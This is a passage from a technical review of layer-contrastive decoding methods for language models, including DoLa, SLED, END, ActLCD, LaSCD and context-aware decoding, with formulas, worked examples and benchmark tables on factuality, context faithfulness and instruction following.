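| Victoria | 0 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 1 | 2.38 | 0.67 |
| Surrey | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Only "Victoria" has a rising logit, so it gets the whole latent distribution and overtakes "Vancouver". Multiplying out the cosine shows why. Its numerator is

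rᵢ − Σ Qₙ(j) rⱼ

which is the rise in token i's logit minus the average rise, weighted by the early prediction. A token gets support only if it rose by more than this average. SLED therefore rewards late rises, as DoLa does, and would also reward a false label that late attention heads copy from the prompt. The difference is that SLED's correction has a limit. No logit can move by more than α, so a token cannot overtake a leader whose logit is more than 2α higher.

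SLED's formula does not take a weighted average of all layers' predictions, although Google Research describes the method that way in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025). In their example, a model should continue "6 x 10" with another "x", to apply a discount, but writes "=" instead. They say that many intermediate layers predict "x" and that SLED uses this. But if the middle layers favoured "x" and the final layer then demoted it, the logit for "x" would fall, and the formula would give "x" little or no support. In a similar example in the original paper, the correct tokens come from the latent estimates, not from the layer predictions.

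SLED assumes that the final layer is closer to the truth than every earlier layer, so that the change from earlier layers to the final one points towards the facts. Zhang, Juan and colleagues tested this on 200 true claims from FACTOR with three Llama 2 models and found that the final layer had the lowest loss. However, they averaged the loss over whole sentences, in which most words are easy to predict. The assumption is least secure for the tokens the final layer gets wrong, which are the ones a decoding method needs to correct.

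The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, written answers and reasoning. They report improvements of up to 20% over existing decoding methods. Rashtchian and Juan also tested Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral, and report gains of up to 16% on two difficult datasets and a running time about 4% longer than DoLa's. Both gains are maximums, so they give little indication of the typical gain. On fixed answers, the value of −1,000 can dominate the totals, as it did with DoLa's constraint, unless k is large enough to include nearly every token of the answers.

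An outside test was much less favourable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, ran SLED on five newer models. Compared with greedy decoding, SLED added an average of 0.15 points on StrategyQA and 0.3 on GSM8K, and it lowered the combined score for written TruthfulQA answers on three of the five models. They were promoting a rival method, and they restricted SLED to the lower or upper half of the layers, which is not quite the version its inventors recommend. Even so, these gains are far smaller than "up to 20%".

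### Weighting each token by its own trajectory

DoLa subtracts the same layer for every candidate token. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of different tokens rise at different depths. In one LLaMA-2-7B example, the probabilities of names such as "Sun" and "Li" started low and jumped in the upper layers, while those of other candidates rose gradually. Their method, END, therefore gives each token its own weight.

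For token v, END takes its probability at each layer in a chosen range and divides by the sum, so that the values q₁(v), q₂(v) and so on add up to 1. It then computes their entropy and adjusts the final probability:

H(v) = −Σ qₗ(v) log qₗ(v)

new score of v = P(v) × e^(−λH(v))

Suppose the range has four layers. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.45 at all of them, so its entropy is log 4, or 1.39. "Olympia" has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.40, which give an entropy of 0.66. With λ = 1, the score of "Seattle" falls from 0.45 to 0.11 and the score of "Olympia" falls from 0.40 to 0.21, so "Olympia" now has the higher score.

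END is based on the assumption that a sudden change in probability marks a fact, but entropy doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the four probabilities of "Olympia" came in the reverse order, they would fall across the layers instead of rising, yet the entropy would be the same. END would therefore give the token the same weight, although its low final probability would usually keep it from being chosen.

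These are the TruthfulQA results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | True | Informative | Both | Refused | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy or ordinary | 58.4 | 80.5 | 39.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 50.6 |
| DoLa | 61.9 | 86.5 | 49.0 | 14.0 | 33.7 | 50.5 |
| END | 66.7 | 94.1 | 61.2 | 5.5 | 34.4 | 51.4 |

The written answers improved far more than the multiple-choice scores, probably partly because of the setting of λ. With a range of 16 layers, the entropy lies between 0 and log 16, so two tokens' weights can differ by a factor of at most 16^λ. Wu and colleagues used λ between 0.25 and 0.5 for fixed answers, which caps the factor at 2 to 4. For written answers they used 1 to 3, which raises the cap to between 16 and 4,096.

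Fewer refusals account for only part of the gain. The share of informative answers that were true also rose, from 49% to 65%. This is better evidence of improved truthfulness than DoLa's result on LLaMA-33B, where most of the gain came from answering more often. But the automatic judges may be too lenient towards confident detail. When asked what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River, the model declined to comment without END, but with END it answered that the carp would probably die from a drop in water pressure at the top. Wu and colleagues present this answer as reasonable and truthful, though the explanation has no apparent basis.

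END had similar effects on written answers from larger Llama 2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. On Qwen 2 7B, END lowered truthfulness by 3 points and raised informativeness by 22. An older Mistral model, v0.1, produced disrupted text with END, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker original predictions. On short factual questions, END gained 2.5 points on TriviaQA and 2.2 on Natural Questions, compared with less than a point for DoLa.

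Wu and colleagues reran DoLa for the written answers but took its multiple-choice scores from earlier work. *PruneCD* tested END on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and did not find the large rise in informativeness.

### Extrapolating beyond the last layer

If a correct token is still rising when the layers run out, a deeper model might have ranked it first. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, try to predict that outcome with straight lines. The procedure has four steps:

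1. Compare the JSD between the last two layer predictions with the JSD between the pair before. If it has changed by more than a set proportion, go on. Otherwise keep the final prediction.
2. Take the most probable tokens and follow each one's probability through roughly the last ten layers. Keep only tokens whose probability rises or falls throughout.
3. Fit a line by linear regression and extend it, usually by five layers.
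4. Use the extrapolated probabilities in place of the final ones in DoLa's subtraction.

Suppose the probability of "Olympia" rises by 0.05 per layer and ends at 0.40, while that of "Seattle" falls by 0.01 per layer and ends at 0.45. Extending both lines by five layers gives 0.65 for "Olympia" and 0.40 for "Seattle", which drops to second place. An extended line can go above 1 or below 0, so the method has to renormalise the results.

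Das and colleagues also choose the early layer by the entropy of its own prediction, without comparing it with the final layer. They use the layer with the lowest entropy for TruthfulQA, because they consider its questions "open-ended", and the layer with the highest entropy for FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K, whose questions they consider factual. A user would have to know the type of question in advance to choose between the two.

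The scores for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA separate the two changes:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Extrapolation without subtraction | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| DoLa with extrapolation | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Lowest-entropy layer, no extrapolation | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Lowest-entropy layer with extrapolation | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |

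On its own, choosing the layer by entropy did no better than choosing it by JSD, and extrapolation alone added little to MC1. Together they gained 4 points over DoLa on MC1 and 5 on MC3. Extrapolating every top token, including those whose values had moved back and forth, lowered MC1 to 30.5. Extrapolating much beyond five layers also lowered scores quickly.

The gains over DoLa were smaller in the larger models, and MC1 fell slightly at 33B. The written TruthfulQA answers are more reliable evidence, since the missing softmax cannot affect them. The share of these answers that were both true and informative rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points over DoLa. Gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points on StrategyQA and GSM8K, and from 0.3 to 0.9 points on FACTOR's Wikipedia set.

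Differences this small need a careful comparison, but the setup here favours the new method. DoLa's scores come from Chuang and colleagues' paper rather than a new run in the same code. Das and colleagues also had more settings to adjust, including the trigger in the first step and the direction of the entropy rule.

In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) apply linear regression to the logits instead of the probabilities, which avoids impossible values because logits are unbounded. They report gains over the baseline of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

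### Learning when to contrast

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who ran the outside test of SLED, question whether a model should contrast layers at every token. For example, DoLa may push a model to start calculating in a maths problem when it should first restate the question. Their method, ActLCD, uses a small network to choose between DoLa's score and the ordinary one at each step. The network takes hidden states and logits from intermediate layers as input, and is trained by reinforcement learning on text in which each token is labelled for whether contrast should apply.

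The network's reward is 1 for correctly contrasting, 2 for correctly not contrasting, −1 for contrasting unnecessarily and −5 for failing to contrast when needed. If p is the probability that contrast is needed, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for contrasting and 2 − 7p for not contrasting. Ignoring effects on later tokens, the network should therefore contrast whenever p is above one third.

The table gives the change from greedy decoding in points. The TruthfulQA figure is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones:

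| Model | TruthfulQA: DoLa | ActLCD | StrategyQA: DoLa | ActLCD | GSM8K: DoLa | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.8 | +16.8 | +1.4 | +7.5 | +0.2 | +7.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | −7.6 | +1.3 | −2.2 | +3.0 | −3.1 | +3.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +13.9 | +19.8 | −2.5 | +0.4 | −2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +13.7 | +15.3 | −1.3 | +2.5 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +2.3 | +8.1 | +1.0 | +6.9 | −4.2 | +0.5 |

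Plain DoLa made the written TruthfulQA answers of four models, including a version of Mistral, both more truthful and more informative. It lowered GSM8K scores in four models and StrategyQA scores in three. ActLCD avoided these losses in every case. This supports the idea that constant contrast harms reasoning, although the comparison isn't like for like, because ActLCD learns from labelled data and DoLa doesn't.

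A simple rule that applied contrast only where the model was confident did not work as well, and its StrategyQA scores were mostly below those of greedy decoding. Applying contrast only where the model is unsure would suit DoLa's purpose better, because the plausibility constraint already blocks changes where the model is very confident.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that DoLa was 13% slower than greedy decoding on Mistral, 33% slower on Llama 3.1 and 54% slower on Gemma 2, compared with 1 to 8% in the original DoLa experiments. Larger vocabularies probably account for much of the increase. ActLCD added another 3 to 5% to the decoding time.

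### Choosing a layer by attention to an image

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, adapted layer contrast to models that answer questions about pictures. Such models divide a picture into a grid of patches, each of which becomes a token. The method, LaSCD, compares each layer's attention on a patch with its attention on the neighbouring patches, and combines these differences across the grid into a single *Laplacian energy*. The energy is higher when attention has scattered peaks than when it varies smoothly.

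The method assumes that a false answer takes hold at the layer with the highest energy, so it subtracts that layer's logits:

new logits = (1 + α) × final logits − α × logits of the highest-energy layer

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives an equivalent formula as the general form of contrastive decoding. Unlike DoLa's, this formula keeps the final prediction and adds the contrast to it.

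Cao and colleagues also argue that the lowest-energy layer often recovers the right answer. When a model hallucinated on a set of yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark, that layer was right 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

On POPE's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 79.8% with ordinary decoding, 81.3% with DoLa and 87.2% with LaSCD. LaSCD's gain is surprisingly large for α = 0.1, because at that setting even a thousandfold difference between "Yes" and "No" in the subtracted layer changes their final ratio only by a factor of two. Part of the gain may come from cutting off unlikely answers, as with the methods Yin and colleagues examined. LaSCD removes all but the most probable tokens, and the ordinary scores are close to those that Yin and colleagues obtained by sampling. DoLa ran with its default settings, while LaSCD used a layer range that suited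 these models.

The caption results are more convincing. LaSCD reduced the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 50.0% to 40.6%. The baseline matches the greedy figure that Bendre and colleagues reported. Subtracting the highest-energy layer accounted for 3 points of the reduction, and adding some of the lowest-energy layer's logits accounted for the rest. Using layer 20 instead of the energy rule gave 45.4%, so choosing a layer for each token did help on this task.

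## Effects of DoLa on following context and instructions

Most tests of DoLa measure how well a model recalls facts from its training. In many applications, the prompt instead contains the facts, for example in retrieved documents, or sets rules for the answer. DoLa favours tokens that gain probability in the later layers, and those gains can come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. If they come mainly from training, DoLa could make a model ignore its prompt.

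### Edited facts in the prompt

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested this by giving models MQuAKE questions with false statements, called edits, in the prompt. One question is about the wrestling programme WWE Velocity. It asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. A model answering from memory would go from Vince McMahon to his wife Linda, then to the United States and English. The edits state that Stan Lee created the programme and that the official language of the US is German. A model that accepts them should go from Stan Lee to his wife Joan, then to the United States and German. Only the second edit changes the answer, because both spouses are American.

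The prompt also contained three to ten demonstrations of similar questions with edited answers. These are the accuracies for the chat versions of Llama 2, in per cent:

| Model | Method | 3 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 10, with written reasoning | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 68.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 54.5 |
| | DoLa | 52.3 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| | ICD | 50.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 29.8 |
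| | ITI | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 31.5 |
| | TruthX | 26.7 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 78.3 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| | DoLa | 58.3 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 35.6 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 55.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 38.6 |
| | ICD | 59.5 | 72.4 | 67.6 | 39.5 |
| | ITI | 64.3 | 74.2 | 65.7 | 34.5 |

ICD subtracts the prediction of a model fine-tuned to hallucinate, and TruthX shifts hidden states along learned "truthful" directions. MeLLo is a prompting procedure that splits a question into steps and checks each answer against the edited facts. Every factuality method lowered accuracy in every setting. DoLa lowered it about as much as most other methods did, and TruthX lowered it much more.

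Bi and colleagues argue that these methods make a model overconfident in its stored knowledge. To test this, they compared the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the edited answer from the stored one. For example, if the two answers were "United States" and "United Kingdom", they would compare "States" with "Kingdom". On 2,000 questions, every method lowered the average probability of the edited answer's token and raised that of the stored answer's token.

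They also plotted hidden states before and after adding the edits. The edits moved the states less with ITI and TruthX than in the unmodified model. This evidence does not apply to DoLa because DoLa leaves the hidden states unchanged.

The probability results apply to DoLa, but they mostly restate the drop in accuracy and don't show why the stored answer became more likely. DoLa also lowered the 7B model's scores on two tests of factual accuracy. Its MC1 score on TruthfulQA fell from 37.6 to 32.9, and its score on FActScore, which checks individual facts in longer answers, fell from 63.8 to 61.3. For this model, the result looks more like a general loss than a trade of faithfulness for factuality.

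### Other explanations for the drop

DoLa may have damaged multi-step reasoning. Bi and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same questions without edits, which would show how much of the loss depends on a conflict with memory. Writing out the reasoning slightly raised the 7B model's accuracy without DoLa but lowered it by four points with DoLa. The researchers suggest that the extra steps give the model more chances to recall stored facts, but the steps also give it more chances to make other mistakes.

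MeLLo's separate steps should reduce this problem, but DoLa still lost 15 points with the 7B model and 28 with the 13B model. However, MeLLo requires the model to follow a complicated format, and some of the failures that Bi and colleagues describe are formatting errors.

DoLa's repetition penalty could also favour the stored answer. "German" appears in the edit and "English" does not, so the penalty would lower only the score of "German". As in the earlier example of a refusal, this effect could be large if the early prediction were nearly uniform. Bi and colleagues do not list the penalty among their settings, so it is unclear whether they used it.

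Sampling answers at a temperature of 0.9 may have added to the losses. DoLa can make a lower-ranked answer more probable without putting it first, as with "Spokane" in the earlier example. The model would then sample "English" more often, even where greedy decoding would still choose "German".

Some answers counted as unfaithful are reasonable. One question asks for the continent of the country of origin of AS Monaco FC, and the edits state that association football began in Italy and that Italy is in Oceania. A model answered "Europe" because the club comes from Monaco. The question seems to ask about the club, in which case the edits are irrelevant.

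### Altered documents and summaries

A simpler test of conflict with memory shows almost no effect. In NQ-Swap, the model answers a question from a document in which the correct name has been replaced by another. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, ran it alongside tests of summaries and instructions. Each cell gives the score with greedy decoding, then with DoLa using the lower and the upper half of the layers:

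| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6, 60.8, 61.0 | 76.1, 76.0, 75.3 | 65.2, 65.3, 65.2 | 72.9, 72.9, 70.5 |
| XSum summaries, factual consistency | 47.6, 47.2, 48.5 | 61.3, 61.1, 60.0 | 65.5, 65.5, 65.7 | 68.7, 65.1, 55.7 |
| IFEval instructions | 70.2, 69.7, 70.2 | 77.5, 77.1, 78.0 | 51.0, 49.5, 49.7 | 52.3, 54.2, 47.3 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9, 65.3, 64.9 | 68.5, 68.0, 67.9 | 76.6, 76.3, 76.5 | 82.1, 82.8, 56.6 |

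IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. MemoTrap tests whether a model can follow an instruction to give a familiar phrase an unusual ending instead of the one it has memorised.

DoLa barely changed the Llama 3 and Mistral scores. This would be expected if the early predictions were nearly uniform, as *PruneCD* measured in Llama 3.1, and no repetition penalty was applied. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on TruthfulQA also barely changed, from 43.9% with greedy decoding to about 45% with DoLa. That fits the earlier suggestion that the penalty, rather than the subtraction, caused the large drop in refusals in *PruneCD*'s experiments.

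Qwen 2 got much worse on summaries and MemoTrap when DoLa used the upper layers. DoLa's subtraction probably made the model's predictions worse in general, rather than making it rely more on memory, because its score also fell on TriviaQA, a test of memory without documents, from 42.8 to 37.8.

DoLa did not harm multi-step reasoning over documents in these models. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning changed by at most 0.2 points in the Llama 3 and Mistral models and rose from 60.6% to 64.5% in Qwen 2. So the losses that Bi and colleagues found may be specific to Llama 2 or to their set-up.

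There is less evidence on summaries. *LayerCake* (2025) includes DoLa in a comparison on HaluEval-Sum, but that test measures how well models detect hallucinations in summaries, not how well they write them.

### Questions with retrieved documents

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *LFD* that DoLa's subtraction goes in the wrong direction when the prompt contains the answer. They removed the passage with the answer from the documents and measured how much each layer of Llama 2 7B changed. The change in attention peaked at layer 21 of 32 and then declined. They conclude that the middle layers bring in information from the documents and the last layers rely more on stored knowledge. This evidence is indirect, since the late layers could also attend less to the passage because earlier layers have already copied its content.

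Their method, Layer Fused Decoding, adds a middle layer's log probabilities to the final ones:

score(x) = log P(x) + log Qᵢ(x)

It picks the layer i in the upper half whose feed-forward block changes the prediction least. These are the accuracies with ordinary decoding, DoLa and LFD, in that order, when the prompt included documents with the necessary information:

| Model | Natural Questions | RGB | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
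|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5, 58.1, 59.5 | 89.0, 87.3, 90.7 | 42.4, 40.0, 45.3 | 29.0, 25.5, 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3, 61.4, 63.6 | 89.0, 89.0, 93.7 | 58.8, 58.8, 60.8 | 53.9, 52.6, 56.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.5, 37.6, 54.1 | 82.3, 50.3, 82.7 | 38.8, 31.0, 45.3 | 26.1, 28.0, 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2, 71.7, 73.8 | 95.7, 95.3, 96.0 | 67.6, 67.7, 70.2 | 62.5, 60.6, 63.0 |

Adding a layer's predictions improved all 16 scores. DoLa mostly made little difference or did slight harm, but it lowered DeepSeek's RGB score by 32 points. But adding the predictions of a randomly chosen middle layer also lowered that score, to 67.0. Some of DeepSeek's middle layers may decode badly, in which case either adding or subtracting their predictions would do harm.

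Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested DoLa in an agent that alternates between written reasoning and searches. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer (F1), using 500 questions per dataset. With Qwen 2 7B, DoLa raised the HotpotQA score from 19.5 to 32.6. When the same model answered from a single retrieved paragraph without the agent, DoLa lowered the score from 27.0 to 20.2. DoLa changed Llama 3 8B's score by at most one point on any of the three datasets, with or without the agent.

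Much of the agent's gain on HotpotQA came from completing the required format more often. Qwen did so on 68.2% of questions with DoLa, compared with 47.9% with ordinary decoding. If unfinished attempts scored zero and the quality of finished ones had stayed the same, the extra completions would have added about 8 of the 13 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DoLa raised the completion rate from 63.8% to 68.7%, but the score fell slightly.

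Murphy and colleagues class DoLa as a method that makes models more faithful to their context, but Bi and colleagues conclude the opposite. The results with retrieved documents don't support either view as a general rule.

### Subtracting the prediction without the context

Context-aware decoding (CAD) addresses the conflict more directly. It uses the same model without the document as the amateur, so the subtraction favours tokens whose probability the document raises. In the NQ-Swap tests by Gema and colleagues, CAD raised accuracy from 60.6% to 74.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 65.2% to 76.1% in Mistral.

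Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, apply the same idea to edited facts. In one example, Llama 2 7B reads that the official language of France is English, then has to name the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. These are the logits of the two answers:

| Answer | Without the edit | With the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 19.27 | 17.58 | −1.69 |
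| English | 12.21 | 17.06 | +4.85 |

The edit has a large effect, but "French" still leads by 0.52. Subtracting the logits computed without the edit would put "English" ahead by 6.54. The full method raised accuracy on MQuAKE from 85.4% to 91.3% in Llama 2 7B and from 31.6% to 54.7% in Llama 3 8B, but it also boosts tokens related to the edit, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

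*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes several methods that compare a model's predictions with and without retrieved documents, including one that uses JSD to set the strength of the contrast at each token. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a decoding method for balancing the model's stored knowledge against retrieved text.

Apparently no one has published a test of DoLa on long answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3 8B can do this, but the tests above scored only its answers to questions about documents. Google has reported results on GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, but for SLED, a different method.

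### Following instructions with T5

Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5. These models use one stack of layers, the encoder, to read the prompt and another, the decoder, to write the answer. Every decoder layer can draw on the encoder's output, so information about the instruction can enter at any depth. The researchers computed next-token predictions from the decoder's even-numbered layers and, as in LaSCD, added the contrast to the final logits, with strength λ.

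On IFEval, DoLa raised the share of instructions followed from 20.4% to 22.9% in the smallest model. The share fell from 26.4% to 23.0% in the Base model and from 28.8% to 25.3% in the XL model, and hardly changed in the Large model. DoLa often helped the models follow instructions to include a keyword, but often made them worse at following instructions to start or end the answer in a certain way.

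In one keyword example, the Large model had to use the word "lacking". At the point where DoLa inserted it, the word ranked as follows:

| Decoder layer | 2 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 22 | 24 (final) | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "lacking" | 192 | 5,585 | 1,156 | 108 | 180 | 5 | 1 |

Layer 22's prediction had the largest JSD from the final layer's, so DoLa subtracted it. "Lacking" had risen sharply after layer 22, and the subtraction moved it to first place. But "generally" and "both" had also risen late, and DoLa moved them to second and third. The subtraction moved up words that rose late, whether or not the instruction required them.

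In the ending example, a blog post must close with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Without DoLa, the XL model wrote only that sentence, which satisfies the automatic check. With DoLa, it wrote about the environment but left out the required ending. Sun, Yong and colleagues suggest that both layers already gave the ending a high probability, so the subtraction barely raised its score, while ordinary prose gained probability in the later layers.

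Invented figures show how one formula can produce both results. With λ = 1, each token's weight is P²/Q:

| Instruction | Token | Early layer (Q) | Final layer (P) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include a keyword | Required word | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 5 |
| | Ordinary word | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2 |
| End with a phrase | Start of the phrase | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| | Start of ordinary prose | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.8 |

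The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives layer-by-layer ranks only for the keyword example. It is also doubtful that the ending example counts as a failure. GPT-4 rated the DoLa answer 7.5 out of 10 and the answer that was only the closing sentence 5.5, because the latter was not a blog post.

The researchers had more success changing the hidden states directly. On MemoTrap's proverbs, they used 100 examples to find a direction that separates the instructed ending from the memorised one, then added it to the hidden states at a middle decoder layer. The Large model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 99.7%. Unlike DoLa, this method requires examples with known right and wrong endings, and the researchers did not test whether the direction helps with other kinds of instruction.
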